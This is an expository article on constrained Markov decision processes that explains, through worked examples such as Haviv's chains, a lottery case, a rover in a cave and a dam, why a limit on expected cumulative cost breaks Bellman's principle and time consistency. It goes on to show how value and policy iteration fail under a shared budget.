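# Why constrained reinforcement learning breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, and why its optimal policies can be random

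## Markov decision processes, Bellman's principle and cumulative constraints

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward in the long run. It relies on a principle that the mathematician Richard Bellman put forward in the early 1950s: a plan that is best from the start is still best from every later situation it leads to. In constrained reinforcement learning, the program learns to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of another quantity, such as energy used or damage done, within a limit.

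A limit on the total cost breaks Bellman's principle. A plan can be the best one from the start and yet, under the same goal and limit, be poor or forbidden from a situation it reaches later. Haviv constructed an example in 1996, and in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011), Chong, Miller and Adaska worked out what remains of the principle. Random choices are never needed without a limit, but under one the best plan may have to choose its action at random in some situation, and every plan that doesn't may earn less.

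Both effects come from the optimisation problem itself, not from imperfect learning, so they would arise even for a planner with complete knowledge of the environment.

### States, actions and policies

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. The definition in *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) also includes a distribution $\mu$ over starting states. Here the sets of states and actions are finite. At every step the decision-maker sees the current state, picks an action and receives the reward, and the process moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state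 and action, not on earlier ones.

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives a reward that arrives after $t$ steps the weight $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of an immediate one. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted sum cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here.

A policy is a rule for picking actions. The most general kind, a history-dependent policy, assigns a probability to each possible action based on all the states and actions so far. A stationary policy uses only the current state, not even the time. A deterministic policy picks one action with certainty, while a randomised policy gives positive probability to more than one action in some state. Unless otherwise noted, "deterministic policy" here means one that is also stationary.

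The value function of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted reward that the policy earns on average from a given starting state:

$$V_r^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \;\big|\; s_0 = s \,\big].$$

The average is over the random transitions and any randomness in the policy. The subscript $r$ stands for reward and distinguishes this function from a similar one for costs, introduced later. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the definition with navigation, where an agent moves one step at a time on a map and earns a reward of 1 on reaching a goal. A policy that needs $d$ steps from a location has the value $\gamma^d$ there, so the policy with the highest value takes the shortest path.

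### Bellman's principle and the optimality equation

Even a small MDP has too many policies to search exhaustively. With $A$ actions and $S$ states there are $A^S$ deterministic policies, about 3.5 billion for three actions and twenty states, not counting history-dependent policies. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) argued that the difficulty comes from demanding too much information. A rule that gives the current decision based on the current state is enough, without the complete sequence of future decisions.

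Bellman's principle of optimality states that, whatever the initial state and first decisions were, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy "must constitute an optimal policy with regard to the state resulting from" those first decisions. In Chong and colleagues' restatement for MDPs, the optimal policy solves the optimisation problem at the initial state and at every state reachable from it.

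The principle must be restricted to reachable states. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample to the looser version that covers every state. In it, a policy takes a bad action in a state that the process reaches with probability zero. The policy is still optimal from the start because that action doesn't affect its expected return. This exception is harmless and can occur without a constraint. The failures under a cost limit are more serious because they occur in states that the process reaches with positive probability.

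In symbols, let $V^*(s)$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Then

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The expression in braces, a one-step lookahead, is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally from the next state onward. The optimal value of a state is the maximum of this expression over actions, and any action that attains the maximum is optimal.

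This equation implies that every finite MDP without constraints has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. We call such a policy uniformly optimal. One may not exist once constraints are added. Even without constraints, one policy may be better than another in some states and worse in others, so it isn't obvious that any policy should be best in all of them, and the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* describe the result as somewhat surprising.

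By the Markov property, once the process reaches $s'$, the earlier states, actions and rewards do not affect what can happen next. The best expected return from $s'$ onward is therefore $V^*(s')$, with the appropriate discount, so a policy cannot do better by remembering how the process got there.

Randomising does not help either. A randomised choice in state $s$ yields a weighted average of the lookaheads of the actions it mixes, which cannot exceed the largest of them. So it is enough to pick a single action with the highest lookahead in each state.

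The actions chosen separately in each state together form an optimal policy, as *The Fundamental Theorem* proves. If the chosen action replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation, the right-hand side still equals $V^*$ in every state. Repeating this step gives $V^*$ each time, and the results converge to the value of the policy that always takes the chosen actions, so that policy's value is $V^*$ in every state. The separate choices are compatible because an MDP without constraints lets the decision-maker combine any action in one state with any action in another.

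### Value iteration and policy iteration

Two classical algorithms turn the equation into a computation, and Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give both in their modern form. Value iteration improves a guess at $V^*$:

1. Start with any guess, for instance zero in every state.
2. In every state, compute the lookahead of each action from the current guess, and make the largest of them the new guess for that state.
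3. Repeat the second step until the guess hardly changes.
4. In every state, pick the action with the largest lookahead.

The procedure works because the update is a contraction. Suppose that two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state. A lookahead averages the guess over the possible next states and multiplies the average by $\gamma$, so the lookaheads differ by at most $\gamma d$, and the maxima do too. Every round therefore shrinks the distance to $V^*$ by at least the factor $\gamma$, whatever the first guess was. By the bound that Chi and colleagues give, the error falls below $\varepsilon$ after at most

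$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{\text{initial error}}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds. For $\gamma = 0.9$, an initial error of 10 and a target of 0.01, that makes about 70 rounds. Contraction also guarantees that the equation has only one solution, so the algorithm cannot settle on a wrong one.

Policy iteration works on the policy directly:

1. Start with any deterministic policy.
2. Compute its value in every state.
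3. In every state, switch to the action with the largest lookahead under these values, and keep the old action if none is better.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no action changes.

This is safe because an improvement in one state never lowers the value of another. Changing a policy's action in a single state $s$ to one with a higher lookahead raises the value of $s$ and of every state from which the process may later reach $s$, and leaves all other values unchanged. *The Fundamental Theorem* gives the general property, monotonicity, which means that higher values in the next states can never produce a lower value in the present one. An algorithm can therefore improve all states in the same round without checking whether the changes conflict. Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies and the values never fall, the algorithm eventually stops at a policy whose values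 satisfy the Bellman equation.

Bellman recommended "approximation in policy space", which starts with a guess at the policy and computes its return. He said its main theoretical advantage was that the successive returns can only rise.

### Adding a limit on the total cost

A constrained MDP has one more function and one more number. The function is a cost $c(s,a)$, which the decision-maker incurs alongside the reward, and the number is the budget $b$. Let $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, with the same formula as before and $c$ in place of $r$. The problem is

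$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi}(\mu) \le b,$$

where

$$V_r^{\pi}(\mu) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,V_r^{\pi}(s), \qquad V_c^{\pi}(\mu) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,V_c^{\pi}(s).$$

In the navigation example, $c$ could be 1 for each step on dangerous ground and 0 elsewhere. A problem may have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to produce every effect relevant here. Some works, including *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025), instead require a utility to reach a minimum level. Negating the utility and that minimum gives a cost and a budget.

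Both the objective and the limit are averages over the starting distribution $\mu$. Without the limit, $\mu$ would not matter, because a uniformly optimal policy has the highest value in every state and so the highest average under any $\mu$. *The Fundamental Theorem* can therefore define an MDP without a starting distribution. In a constrained MDP, the distribution is part of the problem, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) lists it among the objects that define the model.

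Suppose, for example, that the process starts in one of two states with equal probability and the budget is 10. A policy with an expected cost of 16 from the first state and 4 from the second averages exactly 10, so it is admissible. If the process instead starts in the first state three times out of four, the average rises to 13 and the same policy is no longer admissible, even though the states and actions have not changed. Because the budget applies to the average, the cost the policy may incur from the first state depends on the cost it incurs from the second.

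The same reasoning applies to states that the process reaches later. The total counts the cost on every branch, weighted by the branch's probability, so a lower cost on one branch allows a higher cost on another. Value iteration and policy iteration both judge an action by lookahead from its own state, which no longer works. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015) describes this difficulty for a related kind of constraint, on the expected state at each time. The constraint makes the decision rules of different states depend on each other, so backward induction, the finite-horizon counterpart of value iteration, can no longer find the optimal policy. Even a policy that satisfies the constraint can be very hard to find. For the constrained MDP with a cumulative cost, Tercan and Ozay note that the problem has to be solved again whenever the starting distribution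 changes.

The limit in this definition is an expected constraint. It bounds the cumulative cost averaged over all runs, so a single run may exceed it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) therefore describes the model's safety guarantees as only statistical. An almost-sure constraint requires the cumulative cost to stay within the limit with probability one.

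### Where the model came from

The constrained MDP comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run queues, stocks and networks. A single controller often has several conflicting aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, so it is natural to optimise one and constrain the others. Eitan Altman's 1994 paper *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* showed that stationary policies are sufficient for the discounted problem with countably many states and actions, and gave a linear program that computes them. His 1999 monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* became the classic reference. Work in operations research continues, for instance in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which has applications to queue scheduling and inventory management.

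Safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep learning systems from doing damage, adopted the model largely because it makes requirements easy to write down. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* observes that people can usually specify a problem most easily with several objectives, such as safety, efficiency and comfort for an autonomous car. An engineer who knows how much cost is tolerable can set $b$ to that figure. With a penalty subtracted from the reward instead, the engineer has to guess what weight will bring the cost down to the tolerable level. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which takes its applications from drones and computer networks, also treats safety as a design requirement rather than an optional penalty.

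This setup was also technically convenient because a cost has the same mathematical form as a reward, so the methods that estimate $V_r$ from experience can also estimate $V_c$. Recent work such as *SGPC* (2026), which proposes a training method for safe reinforcement learning, still uses this setup, with one expected discounted sum for the reward and another for the cost.

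## Why the best action in a state depends on where the process started

Bellman's principle can fail even in a problem with only one decision. Haviv published the standard example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and Chong and colleagues reproduce it in full. The example uses the model described above, except that rewards and costs are long-run averages per step instead of discounted sums. The cost is 1 in every "bad" state and 0 elsewhere, so the average cost is the fraction of time the process spends in bad states.

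### Haviv's example

The process starts in a state $x$, where the decision-maker has no choice to make. With probability 0.5 it enters chain 1, and otherwise it moves to a state $y$. In $y$, the decision-maker picks action $a$, which leads to chain 2, or action $b$, which leads to chain 3. Each chain is a group of states that the process never leaves once it enters.

| Chain | How the process gets there | Time in bad states | Reward per step |
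|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by chance, from $x$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | action $a$ at $y$ | 0.05 | 10 |
| 3 | action $b$ at $y$ | 0.1 | 20 |

The expected fraction of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. From $x$, the two actions give

$$a:\; 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125, \qquad b:\; 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15.$$

Only $a$ is admissible, although $b$ would double the expected reward from 5 to 10 per step.

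Suppose the same process starts at $y$ instead, under the same limit. Action $b$ leads to bad states 10% of the time, which is within the limit, and it earns 20 instead of 10. So the best action at $y$ is $b$ if the process started there, but $a$ if it started at $x$. The state, the available actions and everything that can happen afterwards are the same in both cases.

Backward induction goes wrong at its first step, even though it checks the limit there. It starts with the last decision, at $y$, where both actions respect the limit, and picks $b$ for its higher reward. There is no choice to make at $x$, so the resulting policy spends 15% of the time in bad states.

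The Markov property still holds, but the limit covers more than the future from $y$ onward. Chain 1 adds $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ to the expected total whatever the decision-maker does, so the branch through $y$ can add at most 0.025.

Randomising would not help from $x$, because a policy that picks $b$ with probability $q$ has an expected bad-state frequency of $0.125 + 0.025q$, which is too high for any $q$ above zero. The best policy from $x$ is therefore deterministic, and so is the best policy from $y$. The best action in a state can thus depend on where the process started even when there is no need to randomise.

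### The starting distribution

In Haviv's example, the best action depends on which of two states the process started in. The best action can also shift gradually with the probabilities of the starting states, as it does in a two-state example from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The 2023 paper *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* works through the same example for two discount factors.

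The states are Left and Right. At Left, the policy can stay, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, or move to Right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. At Right it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which amounts to a credit. The budget is 0. (Both sources state the limit as a minimum on a utility.)

Suppose first that $\gamma = 0$, so that only the first step counts. Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting at Left and $p$ the probability that the policy stays there. The expected reward and cost are

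$$V_r = \beta(1-p) + (1-\beta), \qquad V_c = \beta(1-p) - (1-\beta).$$

Runs that start at Right bring in an average credit of $1-\beta$, and moves from Left use it up. Since every move also earns a reward, the best policy moves as often as the credit allows. For $\beta$ above one half, the cost is exactly zero when

$$p^* = \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}.$$

| Probability of starting at Left | Best probability of staying | Expected reward |
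|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that is optimal for one start can go over budget or earn less reward than possible at another. The policy for $\beta = 0.6$ has an expected cost of $0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 0.2 = \tfrac{1}{3}$ when $\beta = 0.8$, which is over the budget of 0. The policy for $\beta = 0.8$ stays within the budget when $\beta = 0.6$, but it earns only 0.55 there instead of 0.8. So no stationary policy is optimal for every start. Memory would not help, because only the first action matters and there is no history before it.

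The best value $p^*$ depends on $\beta$, which describes how often runs start at Right, even in a run that started at Left. This value is usually neither 0 nor 1, which the later section on randomisation discusses.

The example does not rely on $\gamma = 0$. In general, a move from Left costs 1 immediately and brings later credits worth $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 1/4$ the credits come to 1/3, so a move has a net cost of 2/3. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* derives the condition

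$$p \ge \frac{2(3\beta - 2)}{3\beta - 1},$$

which begins to bind when $\beta$ exceeds 2/3. Starting at Left with probability 7/9, the best policy stays with probability exactly 1/2. Once $\gamma$ reaches 1/2, the later credits pay for the move in full. The limit then rules nothing out, and always moving is best from every start.

### The limit that remains at a later state

Chong and colleagues reply to Haviv with a question: must the remaining decisions be optimal for the *same* problem? They argue that Bellman's principle survives if the limit may change along the way. In Haviv's example, let $f$ be the bad-state frequency from $y$ onward. The limit at $x$ then requires

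$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times f \le 0.125, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f \le 0.05.$$

If the limit at $y$ is 0.05, only action $a$ is admissible, and the policy that was optimal from $x$ is also optimal at $y$. Chong and colleagues describe the difference of 0.075 as the part of the constraint "spent" on the way from $x$ to $y$.

The same calculation works for any limit $d$ on an average cost. If the process reaches $y$ with probability $q$, and the optimal policy has an average cost of $F$ on the other branches, the limit at $y$ becomes

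$$f \;\le\; d + \frac{1-q}{q}\,(d - F).$$

The limit at $y$ tightens when the alternatives have $F > d$ and loosens when they have $F < d$. The factor $(1-q)/q$ makes this change larger when $y$ is less likely.

For discounted totals, the cost before the process reaches $y$ matters as well. If a stationary policy $\pi$ is optimal from the start and reaches $y$ at time $t$ with positive probability, the residual budget at $y$ is

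$$\frac{\text{budget} \;-\; \text{expected discounted cost before } t \;-\; \gamma^t \sum_{s \ne y} P(s_t = s)\, V_c^{\pi}(s)}{\gamma^t\, P(s_t = y)}.$$

The policy $\pi$ must be optimal at $y$ for the residual budget, by an exchange argument. Suppose some other policy earned more from $y$ without exceeding that budget. The decision-maker could then follow $\pi$ up to time $t$ and switch to the other policy if the process is then at $y$. The combined policy would respect the original budget and earn more from the start than $\pi$ does, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is optimal.

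Chong and colleagues prove their theorem differently, for long-run averages and under stronger assumptions. They assume that, for some non-negative Lagrange multiplier, the policy solves the Bellman equation for the reward minus the multiplier times the cost. They show that this equation still holds, with the same multiplier, in every state the policy reaches. The cost limit can fail at a later state, so the theorem has to modify it.

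The theorem also assumes that all the chains the policy can end up in have the same average value. Haviv's example does not satisfy this. Chains 1 and 2 would need the same average reward after subtracting a price $\mu$ per unit of cost, so $0 - 0.2\mu = 10 - 0.05\mu$. This gives $\mu \approx -67$, but the price cannot be negative. The limit of 0.05 is still correct because it follows from the arithmetic above, but it does not follow from the theorem as stated.

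A more practical difficulty is that the residual budget depends on what the optimal policy does elsewhere. This is harmless in Haviv's example because chain 1 contains no decisions, but if every branch contains decisions, the budget of each depends on the choices in the others. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave.

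Tunnel A offers more reward than tunnel B, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks damage the rover's wheels at a cost of 10. The budget for expected cost is 5. The rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues solve, the rover can choose B at the outset, or head for A, take a reading and then decide again. The expected cost of driving through A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "not rocky" reading. The two readings are equally likely, so driving through A whatever the reading has an expected cost of $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$. This policy uses the whole budget and is optimal, with an expected reward of 12, compared with 10 for choosing B at the outset.

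So in half of all runs the rover drives into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8, even though a lower-cost route is open and the budget is 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The decision after a "rocky" reading is right only because the policy's expected cost after the other reading is at most 2, so a planner has to make the two decisions together. It could make them separately if it knew the residual budget, but computing that budget requires the optimal policy it is trying to find. A later section shows how dynamic programming avoids this problem by including the remaining budget in the state.

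### A rare branch with an absurdly loose limit

In Haviv's example, the residual limit is stricter than the original. Chong and colleagues constructed another example, "squander or save", in which the residual limit becomes so loose that it is meaningless.

Suppose a person wins the lottery with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Winners decide whether to squander all their money, and losers decide whether to buy a yacht. The bad states are those in which the person is broke, and the expected fraction of time spent in them must not exceed 30%. A loser is broke 40% of the time with the yacht, which is too much, and 20% of the time without it. Since the person almost always loses, not buying the yacht leaves about 10 percentage points of the limit unused.

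The formula above turns this small surplus into a very large allowance for winners. If losers never buy the yacht, the limit after a win is

$$0.3 + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \times 0.1 \;=\; 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a one-in-a-million lottery, this formula caps the fraction of time that winners may be broke at 100,000.2. A fraction of time cannot exceed 1, so winners effectively have no limit. The limit disappears once $\varepsilon$ falls to 1/8. Chong and colleagues note that squandering is optimal for $\varepsilon$ below 1/11.

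This has nothing to do with winners being able to afford more. The constraint ignores them because they are too rare to affect the average. In a safety problem, an unlikely emergency could take the place of the lottery win, and a policy could then be optimal while behaving recklessly in exactly that emergency. (The calculation assumes that losers do not randomise. If they could buy the yacht with some small probability, they would compete with the winners for the unused part of the limit, and the outcome would depend on who gains more reward per unit of cost.)

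### What the limit should apply to

Haviv blamed the expected constraint itself. He preferred to replace it with a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run average cost to stay within the limit almost surely, rather than change the limit from state to state. A policy satisfies the sample-path constraint from $x$ only if it also satisfies it from every state it can reach. A branch therefore may not exceed the limit just because it is rare, and high costs on one branch don't reduce what is allowed on the others.

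The sample-path constraint solves the problem in the lottery example, because winners may no longer squander their money. In a variant by Chong and colleagues, both winners and losers can choose to buy a yacht. The constraint forbids losers from buying one, because they would be broke too often, but allows winners to, which seems sensible.

Yet a sample-path constraint does not resolve Haviv's own example. Whatever the policy, half of all runs enter chain 1, where the bad-state frequency is 0.2. Those runs exceed a sample-path limit of 0.125, so no policy is admissible. Haviv pointed this out but, according to Chong and colleagues, offered no solution.

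There was already a technical case for sample-path constraints. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan (1989) found that they are equivalent to expected constraints for some classes of problems, but lead to different admissible and optimal policies in many others. With an expected limit on the long-run average cost, there may be no nearly optimal stationary policy. With a sample-path limit that some policy can meet, there is one in every communicating problem, meaning a problem in which some policy leads from any state to any other. A sequel, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, removed the restriction to communicating problems by splitting the states into groups that the process can settle in.

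Chong and colleagues propose instead that a constraint should apply only to what a decision can affect. A decision at $y$ cannot affect whether the process enters chain 1, so chain 1 should not count. If the limit of 0.125 applies to chains 2 and 3 separately, action $b$ is admissible and optimal from both $x$ and $y$, and the conflict disappears. They add that even if the decision-maker had some control at $x$ over entering chain 1, the original limit would remain inappropriate at $y$, because the decision there still could not affect whether the process enters chain 1.

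But this solves a different problem. Under the new rule, a process that starts at $x$ spends 15% of its time in bad states, which is too much if the overall figure has to stay below 12.5%. Which problem to solve depends on what the limit is for. If a company runs a thousand machines under a cap on their total emissions, and half of them are stuck in a dirty mode, the others have to run cleaner, and action $a$ at $y$ is right. If the limit protects the person affected by a particular run, such as a patient receiving a treatment, it is hard to justify tightening or loosening it because of what would have happened to somebody else.

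As a compromise, Ho and colleagues require that, at every point in every run, the cost so far plus the expected cost still to come stay within the budget. The rover must then take tunnel B after a "rocky" reading, but may still use tunnel A after a "not rocky" one. Ho and colleagues regard a worst-case limit as too conservative when the true state is uncertain. For the rover, a limit of 5 on every run would rule out tunnel A completely, because even after a "not rocky" reading there is a 20% chance of a cost of 10. Carried over to average costs, their rule could not be met in Haviv's example, because the expected frequency inside chain 1 would have to be at most 0.125, and 0.2 is unavoidable there.

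### Time consistency

Economists call this kind of conflict time inconsistency. A plan is time consistent if a decision-maker who solves the problem again later, from the state the process has reached, finds no reason to depart from it. In *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, Shapiro (2008) requires that decisions not depend on scenarios that the decision-maker knows can no longer happen. Haviv's example violates this requirement, since at $y$ the process can no longer enter chain 1, yet $b$ is forbidden only because of chain 1.

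Shapiro was writing about risk-averse optimisation; Chong and colleagues connected his requirement to constrained MDPs. Shapiro distinguishes the requirement from Bellman's principle, and one of his examples shows the difference. A planner chooses a threshold at the first stage and later incurs a penalty for losses above it. Treating the threshold as an additional variable makes it possible to write dynamic programming equations. But the best threshold depends on all the scenarios that were possible at the start, so later decisions still depend on some that have become impossible. Similarly, carrying the residual budget forward makes a Bellman equation possible, but the budget's value of 0.05 at $y$ still depends on what would have happened in chain 1.

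Shapiro also remarks that a policy without time consistency can still be carried out. A decision-maker who plans at $x$ to take $a$ at $y$, and then does so, gets the planned result. Problems arise when they re-plan on the way. In Haviv's example, re-planning at $y$ with the original limit leads them to choose $b$, and across all runs the process then exceeds the limit of 0.125. In the rover example, re-planning reduces the reward instead. After a "rocky" reading, a rover that re-plans with a budget of 5 switches to tunnel B. Ho and colleagues point out that heading for A and re-planning on the way earns less than choosing B at the outset, which is itself worse than following the original plan.

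Maximising an expected total is time consistent without a constraint, but adding a constraint can break that consistency. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, stress that a constrained problem may be inconsistent even if its objective and constraint each use a time-consistent measure, because a policy that is optimal today can be inadmissible when someone reassesses the risk tomorrow.

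Other risk measures can lead to even stranger behaviour. Chow and Pavone give an example with a limit on the variance of the total cost. The first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy then always adds 10, so the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25. Another adds 20 if the first step cost 0 and 10 if it cost 10, so the total is always 20 and the variance is zero. If the variance must stay below 25, the decision-maker has to choose the second policy and incur an unnecessary extra cost of 10 whenever the first step costs 0.

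*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) studies the question for problems with a finite number of steps and a limit on the expected final outcome. Its example is a dam that holds up to 20 units of water and starts with 10. Over twelve periods, the operator releases water through a turbine and sells the electricity at known prices. The probability that the dam ends with at least 10 units must be at least 0.9. This requirement is a constraint on an expectation, because a probability is the expectation of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

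An optimal operating rule for the dam can be based on just the current period and water level. But which rule is optimal depends on the initial level and the required probability, so an operator who solves the problem again halfway through, still requiring a probability of 0.9, will generally find a different rule. In a dry year, 0.9 may be impossible to achieve by then, even though the original plan allowed for such years as part of its 10% chance of failure.

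Carpentier and colleagues also show that replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty does not restore consistency. A penalty that produces the required probability from the initial level usually has to change if the operator wants the same probability from a later level. They restore consistency by adding the level of the constraint to the state, as a later section explains.

### Whether the trouble is confined to multichain problems

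The abstract of Haviv's paper attributes the failure to a "multichain" process, and Chong and colleagues also relate it to this feature. A process is unichain if, under every stationary policy, it eventually settles in the same group of states wherever it starts. It is multichain if some stationary policy produces two or more such groups. Haviv's example has three chains that are unreachable from one another. If the failure occurred only in multichain processes, one could avoid it by assuming a unichain process.

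With long-run averages, the best stationary policy in a unichain process does not depend on the starting state. Each stationary policy has the same average reward and the same average cost from every start, because the first steps carry no weight in the long run. A stationary policy that meets the cost limit from $x$ therefore also meets it from $y$, and one that earns more than another from $x$ also earns more from $y$. Almost every run has these same averages, so for stationary policies it makes no difference whether the cost limit applies to the expected average or to the average along the sample path.

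Safe reinforcement learning, however, mostly uses discounted totals, in which the early steps still count. The Left/Right example suggests that the unichain assumption will not help there. The example is multichain, since a policy that always stays at Left never reaches Right. But with $\gamma = 0$, nothing after the first step counts, so we can make every action lead to Left or Right with equal probability. This makes the process unichain, and the best probability of staying is still $(2\beta-1)/\beta$.

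A discount factor of zero may look like a special case, so here is a unichain process with $\gamma = 1/2$, modelled on Haviv's. From $x$, at no cost, the process moves with equal probability to $y$ or to a state $z$. The visit to $z$ costs 20. At $y$, action $a$ costs 1, and action $b$ costs 2 and earns more reward. After $y$ or $z$ the process always returns to $x$, so it keeps visiting all three states under every policy that is stationary. If $m$ is the average cost of the step after $x$, the discounted cost from $x$ satisfies

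$$V_c(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m + \tfrac{1}{4}\,V_c(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_c(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,m.$$

| Policy | $m$ | Discounted cost from $x$ | Discounted cost from $y$ | Long-run average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always $a$ | 10.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| always $b$ | 11 | 7.33 | 5.67 | 5.5 |

Let the budget be 7. From $x$, the decision-maker must always take $a$, because even an occasional $b$ would exceed the budget. From $y$, always taking $b$ is admissible, since it costs only 5.67, and it earns the most. Bellman's principle fails just as it does in Haviv's example. If the budget is replaced by a limit of 5.25 on the long-run average cost, only $a$ is admissible from any of the three states, so the conflict disappears.

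Discount factors closer to 1 make the effect relatively smaller but don't remove it. Suppose that the budget is always just enough for taking $a$ from $x$. A process that starts at $y$ with this budget has some left over, and this amount approaches 4.25 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Since $b$ costs 1 more than $a$, that is enough for about four extra choices of $b$. These choices are a shrinking share of the run because the total budget grows without limit, but the best policy from $y$ still differs from the best policy from $x$.

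## How value iteration and policy iteration fail under a shared budget

Value iteration and policy iteration choose the action in each state separately. Several methods adapt them to a shared budget by adding a check on the cost, and a problem with two states is enough to show where these methods fail.

The process starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$, each with probability 0.5, and ends after one decision. In both states, the safe action has cost 0 and reward 0. The risky action has cost 1 in both states, and its reward is 10 in $s_1$ and 6 in $s_2$. The expected cost must stay within a budget of 0.5.

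| Action in $s_1$ | Action in $s_2$ | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | 0 |
| safe | risky | 3 | 0.5 |
| risky | safe | 5 | 0.5 |
| risky | risky | 8 | 1 |

The best policy takes the risky action in $s_1$ only and earns 5. Randomising cannot improve on this. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the risky action in the two states, the expected reward is $5p_1 + 3p_2$ and the budget requires $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$, so the maximum is 5, reached at $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$.

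### Why the ordinary value function has no Bellman operator

A Bellman operator is the update that value iteration repeats, which looks only at a state's own actions and the states that can follow.

Suppose the reward for the risky action in $s_1$ drops from 10 to 4. That action now adds only 2 to the expected reward, so the best policy takes the risky action in $s_2$ instead. The best action in $s_2$ has changed, although $s_2$ itself has not, and $s_1$ cannot be reached from $s_2$. An update that uses only $s_2$ and its successors must produce the same action in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Keeping a second function for the expected cost does not help, because the costs are also the same in both cases.

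Value iteration and policy iteration still work when constraints restrict the action probabilities in each state separately, so that any permitted choice in one state can be combined with any permitted choice in another. *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (2020) considers constraints of this kind, for which the restricted Bellman update is still a contraction.

Separate limits on $p_1$ and $p_2$ would allow a rectangle of pairs $(p_1, p_2)$, but the shared budget allows the triangle $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$. Some rectangles inside the triangle contain the optimum, such as the one with $p_1 \le 1$ and $p_2 = 0$. An algorithm given this rectangle could choose the two actions separately. But the bounds 1 and 0 are the residual budgets of the two states, and finding them amounts to solving the problem.

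Chang (2023) notes in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* that nobody has established the usual kind of optimality equation for a constrained problem with a fixed starting state or distribution.

### Updating all states at once

Policy iteration normally improves the actions in all states in the same round. The simplest repair switches a state's action to a better one only if the total expected cost would stay within the budget with the other states' actions unchanged.

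The algorithm starts with the safe action in both states. Switching either $s_1$ or $s_2$ alone to the risky action would raise the expected cost to 0.5, which is admissible. The algorithm therefore switches both, and the cost rises to 1, twice the budget. In the next round, the risky action fails the check in each state because the other state already uses the whole budget. The algorithm switches both back and alternates forever between a policy that earns no reward and one that is inadmissible.

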